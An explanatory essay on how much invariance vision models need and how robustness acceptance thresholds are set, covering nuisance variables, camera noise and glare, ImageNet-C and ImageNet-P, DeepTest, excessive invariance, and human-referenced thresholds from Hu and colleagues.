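# How much invariance vision models need, and how robustness thresholds are set

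## What invariance is and what a threshold has to specify

A vision model is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as "there is a pedestrian at the left kerb" or "the traffic light is red". The same pedestrian can appear in endlessly many different images. When the sun goes down, the car gets closer to the pedestrian, or a mechanic mounts the camera ten centimetres lower, almost every pixel changes but the right answer stays the same. If the model's output also stays the same, the model is invariant to that change.

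No real model is invariant to every change it will encounter, so whoever tests or approves one has to decide how much change it must withstand and how much performance it can acceptably lose. People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about that decision. Some of the disagreement is only about words, and defining a few terms removes it.

### Nuisance variables, invariance and tolerance

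A nuisance variable, such as lighting, distance or camera angle, changes the image but not the right answer for the task. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines this using mutual information, I, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. If y is the right answer, a variable n is a nuisance for the task when I(y; n) = 0. If z is what the network computes from the image x, the network is invariant to n when I(z; n) = 0, so knowing z would not help someone guess the lighting, for example. For a fixed function f and a transformation g, such as a shift or rotation of the image, invariance means that f(g·x) = f(x) for every g.

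Whether a variation is a nuisance depends on the task. Colour is a nuisance for a model that has to find traffic lights, because red and green lights are both traffic lights. But a model that has to tell red lights from green ones needs colour, so it cannot be invariant to it. Similarly, distance is a nuisance when detecting people, but not when estimating how far away they are. *Visual Representations* (Soatto and Chiuso, 2014) lists viewpoint, partial occlusion and illumination as nuisances, but adds that this depends on the task. Removing a nuisance can also remove information the task needs. Some software removes lens flare from driving images before the detector runs, and *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that it sometimes removes or distorts the traffic lights too.

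Strict independence doesn't hold on real roads. Fewer people walk at three in the morning, so darkness carries some information about whether a pedestrian is there. *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on models that predict a learned representation of what comes next rather than the next image, uses a looser condition, under which the nuisance adds no information about the target once the relevant part of the image is known. This is closer to what testers mean, because when a pedestrian is in plain view, darkness adds no information about whether they are there.

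A detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is fully invariant, but it is useless. Achille and Soatto therefore pair invariance with sufficiency, meaning that the representation z keeps all the information the image x contains about the answer y. They prove that any sufficient z satisfies I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y), so z can contain no more information about the nuisance n than the amount it keeps about the image beyond what the task needs. z also cannot contain more information about the answer than x does, so if darkness has removed the pedestrian from the image, training cannot recover her. Accuracy can therefore stay level across a range of light only while the image still contains the answer.

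Tolerance is weaker than invariance and more practical. It allows the output to change as long as performance stays above a stated level over a stated range of conditions. The literature does not distinguish the two carefully. Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues, in *Comparing State-of-the-Art Visual Features on Invariant Object Recognition Tasks*, use the words as synonyms, and neuroscientists often call cells "invariant" when they are reporting tolerance over a limited range. Okamura, Fukano and colleagues (2025), in *View-invariant object representation in anterior and posterior inferotemporal cortex*, cite a range of 30 to 60 degrees of viewing angle for single cells in the last visual area of the brain's object-recognition pathway. For size, *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* cites a finding that about 20 percent of cells in the front part of that area respond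 across more than four octaves (a sixteenfold change), while about 40 percent respond across less than two (fourfold).

### What distance and light do to an image

A camera behaves, to a good approximation, like a pinhole. The height of an object in the image is

h ≈ f × H / d

where h is the height in pixels, f the focal length expressed in pixels, H the object's real height and d its distance. For a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that gives 68 pixels at 25 m and 34 pixels at 50 m. Twice the distance means half the height and a quarter of the area. A box around a pedestrian is on average about 0.41 times as wide as it is high, so at 50 m the model has a patch of roughly 14 by 34 pixels to go on.

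The ratio of width to height comes from *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues. Their car-mounted camera had this same focal length (480 pixels of image height across a vertical field of view of 27 degrees). They filmed about ten hours of ordinary driving in Los Angeles and sorted the pedestrians by height in the image into near (80 pixels or more), medium (between 30 and 80) and far (30 or less). The medium group contained 69 percent of them. Human annotators had trouble identifying pedestrians reliably below 30 pixels. A car travelling at 55 km/h is about four seconds away from a person who appears 30 pixels tall.

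A requirement in metres is incomplete without the camera's focal length. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the same pedestrian is 68 pixels tall at 50 m, so a model that fails at 50 m with one camera may pass with another.

Low light damages an image differently, by increasing noise relative to the signal. Photons arrive at random, so the number a pixel collects in one exposure typically deviates from its average, N, by about √N. This variation is called shot noise. At 10,000 photons the deviation is 100, or 1 percent, which is too small to notice. At 100 photons it is 10, or 10 percent, and an evenly grey coat looks speckled. *Instrument-limited pixel-level SNR bounds from optical throughput* (2025) derives that the signal-to-noise ratio is also √N, so a hundredfold loss of light reduces it tenfold. Cooling the sensor reduces noise from heat, but *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026)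 describes shot noise as a fundamental limit for ordinary light sources. The electronics also add noise when they read out each pixel, and in low light this read noise can be about as large as the signal, according to *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning* (2025).

Brightening a photograph taken at dusk brightens the noise along with the subject. Dividing the pixel values of a daytime photograph by ten to simulate dusk produces a dark image with daytime noise, which is probably an easier test than real dusk.

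Glare reduces contrast by adding light. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani, 2024) explains that an ideal camera would focus a point of light onto one pixel, but in a real camera some of that light scatters and reflects inside the lens and camera body and lands on other pixels, as far away as the opposite corner. The usual sources are a low sun, oncoming headlights and snow, and car cameras often have simple lenses without anti-glare coatings because of cost and size. Suppose a dark coat sends 200 photons to each pixel and the wall behind it sends 400, so the wall is twice as bright. If glare adds 1,000 photons to every pixel, the counts become 1,200 and 1,400, and the wall is only 17 percent brighter. The scattered light also adds shot noise, raising the typical deviation from 14–20 photons to about 36. The difference is still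 200 photons, but the noise is roughly twice as large. If the pixels reach their maximum value, the difference disappears. Flare can also create bright shapes where there is no object, so it can cause false detections as well as missed ones.

Engineers can measure all this at the camera. The engineering association IEEE (2025) has published a standard with uniform test methods for the image quality of automotive cameras, and its working group's current project covers flare, dynamic range, contrast, noise and resolution. These tests describe the image that reaches the model but don't measure how it affects the model's output. IEEE (2018) warned in a white paper that biological vision and computer systems do not necessarily interpret useful information in the same way, so an image that looks fine to an engineer may be unsuitable for the model.

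### The three parts of an acceptance threshold

"The detector must work at night" is too vague to test. An acceptance threshold has to state the range of conditions the model must handle, the performance required within that range, and the confidence with which the tester must show that performance.

A threshold has to specify the range of variation in units (pixels, degrees, lux), and the range has to cover the middle as well as the ends. Pinto and colleagues placed computer-rendered cars and planes on random natural backgrounds and widened the variation in seven steps, from none to rotations of up to 90 degrees combined with large shifts in position and size. At each step, a model had to recognise objects across the entire range, not just at the extremes.

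Specifying performance involves two choices. One is whether to use the average over the range or the worst case within it. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, changed one factor at a time and reported how far average accuracy fell below accuracy on standard views. For models trained further on the test's object classes, the loss was about 20 percentage points for object size and about 3 for the colour of the light. An average loss of 3 points could mean a small loss under every colour, or no loss under most colours and a collapse under one.

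A threshold also has to specify whether answers must stay correct or just stay the same. Correctness preservation requires that accuracy on the changed images be no lower than on the originals. Prediction preservation requires that the model give the same answer before and after the change, right or wrong. A model can easily meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, a detector that misses 5 pedestrians out of 100 by day and 5 different ones at dusk is equally accurate in both conditions, but ten of its answers have changed. A detector that misses the same 20 people in any light preserves every prediction but performs poorly in all conditions.

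Confidence depends mostly on how many independent cases the tester has. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector finds at least 99 percent of pedestrians, the tester needs at least 299 independent pedestrians with no misses, because a detector that finds exactly 99 percent would pass that test just under 5 percent of the time. Independence is hard to achieve. The dataset of Dollár and colleagues has 350,000 boxes around pedestrians but only about 2,300 different people, so each person appears about 150 times on average, and 150 frames of one man crossing the road are worth far fewer than 150 independent tests.

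### One detector at four light levels

There are three main positions on where the threshold should lie. The first is to treat every loss of performance as a defect and reduce it as far as possible, usually measuring it on corruption benchmarks (test sets of artificially degraded images). The second is to match people, so that the model loses no performance within the human-tolerated range, the range of image change over which people's performance does not measurably fall. The third is to start from success at the task, such as stopping in time, and work back to the performance the vision model must deliver.

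In this invented example, a pedestrian detection task needs a recall of 0.93. Recall is the share of the pedestrians present that the detector, or a person looking at the same images, finds.

| Light | Detector's recall | Human recall | Strict invariance | No loss where people lose nothing | Task needs 0.93 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full daylight | 0.99 | 0.97 | baseline | baseline | pass |
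| Overcast | 0.97 | 0.97 | fail | fail | pass |
| Dusk | 0.94 | 0.97 | fail | fail | pass |
| Unlit night | 0.80 | 0.85 | fail | no requirement | fail |

Under strict invariance, the detector fails as soon as the sky is overcast. Equal recall would not have proved invariance, since the detector could still have missed different people in each condition. Under the human rule, it fails in overcast light and at dusk, but the large drop at night does not count against it because people get worse there too. Under the task rule, only the drop at night matters. Whether the detector fails because of it depends on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, so a detector on a delivery robot that doesn't run after sunset passes.

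In the overcast row, the detector does exactly as well as people but still fails the human rule, because that rule compares the detector with its own daylight score, which is two points higher. Strict invariance also uses the daylight score as its baseline. A worse detector, with a recall of 0.80 in all four conditions, would show no loss under either rule but would fail the task in every condition.

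None of these verdicts used an average across conditions. Weighting the four conditions equally gives the detector a mean recall of 0.925, just short of what the task needs. Weighting them by time on the road, say 70 percent daylight, 20 percent overcast, 8 percent dusk and 2 percent unlit night, raises the mean to 0.978. The detector would then pass comfortably, even though it misses one pedestrian in five in the dark.

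The pass at dusk is also less certain than it seems. If the 0.94 came from 100 pedestrians, a detector with a true recall of only 0.90 would score at least that well more than one time in ten. To show with 95 percent confidence that true recall is above 0.93, the tester would need about 1,500 different pedestrians at dusk, and the detector would still have to find 94 percent of them.

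## The case for as much invariance as possible

In the example with four light levels, the detector failed the strict invariance requirement on an overcast day, even though it still found 97 of every 100 pedestrians. That requirement seems too demanding for a detector with one known use, but it is more reasonable for a model whose uses nobody knows yet.

Many developers now build vision systems on a backbone, a large network that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images, and adapt it to their own task. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a backbone trained without human labels, which the researchers tested on image classification by training a linear classifier on its output. Other people could use the same network to count seals in drone images or look for cracks in a tunnel. Its developers don't know what the task will be, so they can't use it to set a robustness threshold, and every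 system built on the network may inherit its weaknesses.

Small losses in accuracy can also be signs of a larger problem. If only the brightness of an image changes and the model's prediction changes too, something other than the object influenced the prediction. The developer usually doesn't know what it was, so she can't tell where else it will matter. A two-point loss under cloud might be harmless, or it might come from a dependence on sharp shadows that reduces accuracy far more at night.

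The remaining argument is that a pass mark gives developers no incentive to improve a model that already meets it. In the example, the detector passed the task rule at dusk while missing six of every hundred pedestrians. A few more weeks of training might halve that number.

These arguments are reasons to make models as invariant as possible, but they don't require every loss to reach zero or define when a model is good enough to release. The most widely used test of this kind has no pass mark either.

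### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a corruption benchmark called ImageNet-C. They started from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and wrote programs that damage them in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
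- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. The programs add random variation where possible, so no two images have the same fog. None of the corruptions changes the distance to the object or moves the camera around it.

The researchers asked others not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark was meant to test how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen in training. Earlier studies had found that a network trained on one type of blur does not necessarily cope with another.

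Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides the object, while a change in brightness rarely does. To put them on a similar scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

where E(s,c) is the share of images that the model gets wrong at severity s. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition, and lower is better.

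Suppose that AlexNet gets 55, 65, 75, 85 and 90 percent of images wrong at the five severities of fog, and a newer model gets 34, 42, 54, 68 and 77 percent wrong (all invented numbers). The sums are 370 and 275, so the newer model's corruption error for fog is 275/370, or 74 percent, which means it makes about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet.

The newer model may score better in fog only because it makes fewer errors on clean photographs. AlexNet's clean error rate is 43.5 percent, and that of ResNet-50, a widely used later network, is 23.9 percent. Summed across the five severities, fog adds 370 − 5 × 43.5 = 152.5 points to AlexNet's error. If the newer model has ResNet-50's clean error rate, fog adds 275 − 5 × 23.9 = 155.5 points to its error, slightly more than for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the ratio of these added errors the relative corruption error, which here is 102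 percent.

The real ResNet-50 shows the same pattern, with an mCE of 76.7 percent and a relative mCE of 105 percent. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and the ResNets. Some larger networks did improve on both measures, such as ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2 percent and a relative mCE of 80.1 percent. The relative score is therefore the better guide to invariance, since a developer can lower the ordinary mCE just by making the model more accurate on clean images.

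Both scores give all 15 corruptions the same weight, so frost on the lens counts as much as motion blur. The researchers' formal definition of corruption robustness instead weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world. Equal weights are a defensible guess for a model whose uses are unknown, but a poor one for a delivery robot in Lisbon, where frost is rare.

The companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether a model's answers stay the same, whereas corruption error measures whether they are correct. ImageNet-P turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames that differ only slightly, for example by sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time. Its ten perturbations include small rotations, tilts and changes of scale, so it comes closer than ImageNet-C to testing viewpoint and distance. The flip probability is the share of steps from one frame to the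 next at which the model's top answer changes. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and averaging over the perturbations gives the mean flip rate.

When the scale changed gradually, ResNet-18 changed its answer at 15.6 percent of the steps, or nearly five times in a sequence of 31 frames. The object was the same throughout, so nothing in the scene can explain most of those changes. This is good evidence for treating instability as a warning, because measuring accuracy alone would not reveal it. Adding batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales signals inside the network, made one network more robust to corruptions but less robust to perturbations. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), however, reported large improvements on benchmarks for both from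 a single training method.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ImageNet-C, though they now often test on newer sets of corruptions as well. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, also tests on ImageNet-C̄, which has 10 other corruptions, and on ImageNet-3DCC, whose 12 corruptions imitate distortions in a three-dimensional scene. These extra tests ease the worry that developers will stop at a fixed target, since a model tuned to the original 15 corruptions is also tested on others.

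*DINOv3* reports the best ImageNet-C robustness among the backbones it compares. Smaller models still lose a lot of accuracy on corrupted images. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests two small vision transformers, DeiT-S and ViT-S, with a method that speeds them up by reducing the number of image patches they process. In the better of two versions, they get 51 and 49 percent of images right on ImageNet-C̄ at the highest severity, and 43 and 42 percent on ImageNet-3DCC. Accuracy varies widely by type of corruption. DeiT-S is right on 67 percent of images with "brownish" noise but only 16 percent of images with bit errors. Both models are much smaller than the largest available, so these scores don't show the limit of current technology.

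*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE formula to models that answer questions about images, using 49 types of corruption. The best scores are 62.9 percent on the MMBench questions (Qwen3-VL-30B) and 85.0 percent on the MMMU-Pro questions (InternVL3.5-14B). These scores aren't comparable with ResNet-50's 76.7, because the benchmark divides by the errors of a different reference model on a different task. As with the original mCE, models with high accuracy on clean images tend to get better scores whether or not they degrade gracefully.

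So there is no mCE score at which a developer has finished. That is an advantage for someone who wants as much invariance as possible, but someone who has to sign an approval must do a good deal of interpretation, which includes looking at evidence on whether benchmark gains carry over to new data.

### Metamorphic testing and DeepTest

Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, doesn't need the labeled photographs that ImageNet-C requires. The tester states how the output should respond to a change in the input, then checks whether it does. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applies the method to driving software, explains it with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still tell that a program has a bug if it gives different results for 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π, or if its result for −1.3 isn't the negative of its result for 1.3.

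Invariance is the special case in which the output should not change. The method also covers changes to the input that should alter the output in a known way. For example, if a tester mirrors a picture of a bend in the road from left to right, the steering angle should change sign.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied metamorphic testing to three networks that had done well in a public self-driving competition. Each network takes camera images and produces a steering angle. The researchers changed the brightness and contrast of real road images, blurred, shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated them, and added artificial fog and rain. Fog doesn't move the road, so under the simplest rule any change in the steering angle counts as a fault.

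The researchers considered this rule and rejected it as too strict. There is usually no single correct angle for an image, because a car can safely steer a little to either side, and an exact rule would have produced a large number of false alarms. They replaced it with

(human angle − model's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE

where MSE is the model's own mean squared error on the original images, measured against the human driver's angles, and λ is a number that the tester chooses. A larger λ permits a larger deviation. These are the numbers of faults they counted across the three networks:

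| λ | Simple changes (brightness, blur, small shifts, etc.) | Fog | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

They used λ = 5 for their main results. A search that combined several changes found 820 more faults, bringing the total to 6,339. They checked the reported faults by hand and judged 130, about 2 percent, to be false alarms. This low rate suggests that most of the reported faults were real, but the check could not reveal dangerous deviations that the margin had let through.

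The margin is also wide. The networks' outputs run from −1 to 1, representing 25 degrees of steering in either direction. If the reported errors are in the same units, a network with an MSE of 0.06 is allowed to deviate by √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or about 14 degrees. The least accurate of the three networks had an MSE of 0.10, so its margin is nearly 18 degrees. A model that is less accurate on ordinary images therefore gets an easier test. Tian and colleagues chose λ to balance false alarms against missed faults, rather than deriving it from how far a car can drift before it leaves its lane.

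Their rule started as a demand for identical outputs but became a tolerance around the human driver's steering angle. It no longer tests invariance in the strict sense either, because it doesn't compare the model's outputs with each other. With a 14-degree margin, a network passes if it steers 10 degrees too far left in clear weather and 10 degrees too far right in fog, although its output has changed by 20 degrees. A network that steers 15 degrees too far left in both conditions fails, even though its output is the same relative to the driver's.

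The researchers made a second adjustment because rotating an image by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, so a different output is not necessarily a fault. For the simple changes, they counted only those settings at which the average error stayed close to its original value (within 0.03 for the figures in the table). This filter removes many false alarms, but it can also remove real faults, because the average error can rise sharply either when the right answer has changed or when the network is failing on most of the images.

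The results still give some support to people who want to reduce every loss. One network accounted for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog faults and a different one for 650 of the 741 rain faults, so testing only one kind of weather would have missed a serious weakness. When the researchers retrained the third network with some of the foggy and rainy images, its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on the remaining foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on the remaining rainy ones. Its error on the original images also fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09, so more tolerance did not reduce accuracy in this case. However, the test used the same kind of artificial weather as the retraining.

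### Excessive invariance

The main objection to maximising invariance is that a model can ignore changes that should alter its output. In the extreme case, a detector outputs "no pedestrian" for every image, which anyone would notice. Excessive invariance is harder to spot in a model that is otherwise accurate.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that can be run backwards to turn its final values into an image. It classified images about as accurately as ResNet-18. Only some of the final values determine the class. The researchers combined those values from one image with the remaining values from another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. They could put almost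 any content into the picture without changing those probabilities. A different method produced similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152, with nearly identical outputs.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" traces the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the class but gives it no reason to use the rest. In one experiment, the researchers added a pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that revealed which digit it was. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors, but it had become invariant to the shape of the digit. Without the pixel, it got 73.8 percent of the digits wrong, although they were as legible as before. When the experiment used background textures instead of the pixel, the error was 87.8 percent, close to the 90 percent expected from guessing.

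The reversible network made fewer errors when its training objective was changed to penalise leaving information about the class in the ignored values. Its error rate fell from 57.1 to 34.7 percent in the pixel test and from 73.7 to 60.0 percent in the texture test, but it still misclassified more than a third of the digits, all of which were perfectly readable.

These networks became too invariant by accident. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that developers can also make models too invariant by pursuing robustness. The paper studied models trained to resist an attacker who makes small changes to an image. One model had a mathematical proof that it would classify 87 percent of the test digits correctly as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The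 proof assumes that such a change never turns one digit into another.

Changes within this limit can make a digit look like a different one. The researchers wrote a program to find such changes, and one of them also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. In 37 percent of the program's images and 88 percent of the handmade ones, at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a new digit. On the program's 100 images, the certified model gave the original label 96 percent of the time, as the proof would suggest. The proof was correct, but the model agreed with the people on only 63 percent of these images and 12 percent of the handmade ones.

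The more robust models tended to do worse. On the program's images that had changed people's answers, a network with no special protection agreed with people 51 percent of the time, while a model designed to resist this kind of change agreed 8 percent of the time. The effect appeared even in models trained to resist changes of less than 0.1. It didn't show up in ordinary test scores because the digits in this dataset are so clean and uniform that crude features work well. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and it survives large changes to individual pixels.

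A defender of maximum invariance can reply that these developers picked the wrong set of changes. They defined "small" by the numerical size of the change, which has little to do with meaning. Tramèr and colleagues themselves illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by the same numerical amount as adding random noise that people can't see. A model that must ignore every change of that size must also ignore the pineapple, which nobody asking for invariance to fog or dusk wants.

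I find no fault with this reply as far as it goes.

 

Seeking as much invariance as possible works best for nuisances that a tester can name and simulate. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a testing framework that selects corruptions to suit a model's field of use and measures how often they change its answers. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always agrees with human labels would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, so no tester can specify the full set of harmless changes in advance. When they added small rotations and shifts, which are harmless, to the training of their robust models, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than the unprotected network.

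Even a well-chosen nuisance stops being harmless when it is strong enough, as when thick fog hides a pedestrian. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that their corruptions range from "negligible to pulverizing", yet their benchmark keeps the original label at every severity. An invariance requirement therefore needs an upper limit on each change, which asking for as much invariance as possible doesn't provide. It also needs tests in which the right answer changes, such as removing the pedestrian, so that a model can't pass by ignoring pedestrians.

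### Robust answers without invariant representations

Some researchers look for invariance in the activity of a network's artificial neurons, on the theory that if this activity is stable, the network's answers will be too. *Align & Invert* (2025) reports that the internal features of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, change little when an image is blurred or reduced in resolution. That result comes from 100 images and doesn't show whether a classifier using those features would still give the right answer.

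Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, tested the theory directly. They trained networks on faces and on ImageNet photographs, but included altered images, such as blurred or rotated ones, for only some categories. For example, a network might see sharp and blurred pictures of dogs but only sharp pictures of cats. If it had learned to ignore blur, it should also recognise blurred cats.

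They also measured invariance in individual neurons. If a neuron's activity is a for the original image and b for the altered one, its score is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

which is 1 when the activity is the same and 0 when the neuron responds to only one of the two images. Activities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of 0.86. They left out images to which a neuron hardly responds, because a neuron that is silent both times is invariant but contributes nothing.

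When only a few categories had appeared in altered form during training, the networks recognised altered images of those categories almost perfectly, but they had little internal invariance and did badly on altered images from the other categories. They seem to have used the alteration as a clue to the category, since they tended to mistake altered images from other categories for the ones they had seen altered. If only dogs are blurred in training, for example, a network can learn that a blurred picture is probably a dog. A pedestrian detector could learn the same shortcut if most of its night-time training images contained pedestrians. It would have excellent recall at night but would also report people on empty roads.

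As the researchers altered images from more categories in training, the neurons became more invariant and the networks got better at recognizing altered images of the remaining categories. Invariance and accuracy rose together for every type of change, though invariance grew about twice as much for local changes like blur as for geometric ones like rotation. The pattern held in three older network designs (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and Inception), with one type of change at a time. It is an open question whether it holds for current backbones, or when darkness, rain and distance vary together.

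This is a reason not to make invariant representations part of an acceptance threshold. The requirement would reject some networks that give the right answers in every condition they will encounter. A high invariance score also wouldn't guarantee good answers, because a small internal change can change the final decision. Testing the answers is more direct for a detector that has a fixed list of objects and was trained on all of them in all the relevant conditions.

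The developer of a backbone, by contrast, can't test categories that her users haven't thought of yet. In these experiments, internal invariance was associated with success on combinations that the network had never seen. This gives her a reason to measure invariance as a clue to how the network will generalise, while still judging the network by its answers on categories and conditions held out of training.

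## The case for matching what people can see

The second position is that a machine taking over a task from people should tolerate any image change that doesn't impair them. Testers can identify those changes by showing people the images. This gives a measured limit on how thick fog can get before a missed pedestrian no longer counts against the model. Asking for as much invariance as possible sets no such limit, and the five fog severities in ImageNet-C are settings its developers picked.

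The argument is strongest on the road, where everyone already relies on what drivers can see. Engineers size road signs for human eyes. A pedestrian crossing the street in light rain assumes that the approaching driver can see her, and she can't know that the car's detector fails in those conditions. The legal standard of a competent and careful human driver is based on a similar comparison. A threshold based on human performance also means that a developer can't blame a missed car on a poor image if ordinary people recognised the car in a fifth of a second.

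### How Hu and colleagues found the limit

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this idea into a requirement that a program can check. They first needed a scale for the size of a change. The settings of an image-editing program won't do, because brightening a dark photograph makes a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one by the same amount makes it harder. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the changed copy. Their measure of visual change is

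Δv = 1 − VIF

Δv is 0 for an untouched image and 1 for an image that has lost all its visual information. It is also 0 when the change improves the image or when, according to a second formula, people couldn't see the change.

To choose image transformations for the experiment, the researchers compared 50 candidates with a checklist of hazards for computer vision. They judged 45 relevant to safety, kept the 31 of those that can vary continuously, and used eight.

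About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and the participant then said whether the photograph showed a car. For each transformation, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and changed photographs and collected five answers per image.

They then sorted the pairs by Δv, divided the scale into equal intervals and fitted a smooth curve to reduce the effect of outliers. In each interval, they used a one-sided binomial test to compare people's accuracy on the changed images with accuracy on the originals. This test gives the probability of a score that low if the change had made no difference. The limit for correctness is the point where the drop in accuracy becomes statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A second limit marks where answers on the changed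 images start to disagree with answers on the originals. Nobody saw both versions of a photograph, so this limit is based on comparing different people's answers.

These are the limits for ImageNet photographs and for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small, low-resolution images on which the researchers tested only four of the changes:

| Change | ImageNet, correctness | ImageNet, prediction | CIFAR-10, correctness | CIFAR-10, prediction |
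| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| RGB shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |

On ImageNet photographs, people's accuracy held until frost reached a visual change of 0.84. The contrast result is odder because accuracy held until 0.77, but answers began to change at 0.28. Between those points, people got different photographs wrong but not noticeably more of them. On CIFAR-10, the order of these two thresholds is reversed, and I wouldn't read much into either gap without a repeat of the experiment.

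### The requirement inside the range

Within these limits, the model has to meet two requirements. Correctness preservation is

m(changed images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(original images)

where m is the model's accuracy and t_c is the human limit for correctness. Prediction preservation is

s(pairs with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(pairs with Δv ≤ ε)

where s is the share of pairs on which the model gives the same answer before and after the change, t_p is the human limit for prediction, and ε is a very small change. The comparison with barely changed images is there because comparing the originals with themselves would always give 100 percent agreement, and the requirement would then amount to strict invariance. The second requirement needs no labels, so an engineer can check it on any footage she has.

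People decide only how far the range extends. As under strict invariance, the required performance inside it is the model's own score on unchanged or barely changed images, with no loss permitted.

The rule is also stricter with the model than with people. People count as unaffected unless the data show a drop in accuracy, while the model counts as affected unless the data show that there isn't one. Suppose people are right on 95 percent of the originals and an interval contains 250 answers. A one-sided test would detect only drops of about 2.5 percentage points or more. With 2,500 answers, it would detect a drop of about 0.75 points, and the limit would probably move down the scale. A smaller experiment therefore tends to widen the range over which people count as unaffected and make the test harder for the model.

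### Thirteen models and a margin of loss

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. ResNet50 on Gaussian noise shows how close a failure can be. The network classified 99.53 percent of the original photographs correctly and 99.08 percent of the noisy ones. The gap was 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass, a model needs

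gap + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0

and for ResNet50 the left side is 0.0045 + 0.0100 = 0.0145, so it fails.

ResNet50 would have failed even if it had been equally accurate on noisy and clean photographs, because the second term alone is 0.01. To pass with the same standard deviation, it had to score a full percentage point higher on noisy photographs than on clean ones, which would have meant getting 100.5 percent of the noisy ones right. A model whose accuracy truly didn't change would fail this test 95 percent of the time, so the failure of all 13 models is weak evidence that they are unreliable.

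If the rule permitted a loss of two percentage points, ResNet50 would pass, because 0.0145 ≤ 0.02. With a margin of one point, it would fail on correctness but pass on prediction preservation, where the gap of 0.0011 and standard deviation of 0.0045 give a value of 0.0085, below the 0.01 limit.

A margin would also separate models that the zero-loss rule treats alike. The ImageNet networks lost at most about half a point of accuracy under noise, frost, brightness and blur, while the CIFAR-10 networks lost between 2.1 and 5.9 points under JPEG compression. If the standard deviations are similar to ResNet50's, a two-point margin would pass all of the ImageNet networks and none of the CIFAR-10 networks.

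A margin of two percentage points may still be far too large. ResNet50 misclassified 47 in 10,000 original photographs and 92 in 10,000 noisy ones, so noise within the human range already nearly doubled its errors. A two-point margin would allow 247 errors in 10,000, more than five times the original number. An approver who wants to keep the human comparison could set the margin at the smallest drop in accuracy the experiment could have detected in people, which would at least treat people and the model alike. The human data can't be used to decide how many extra errors are acceptable on the road.

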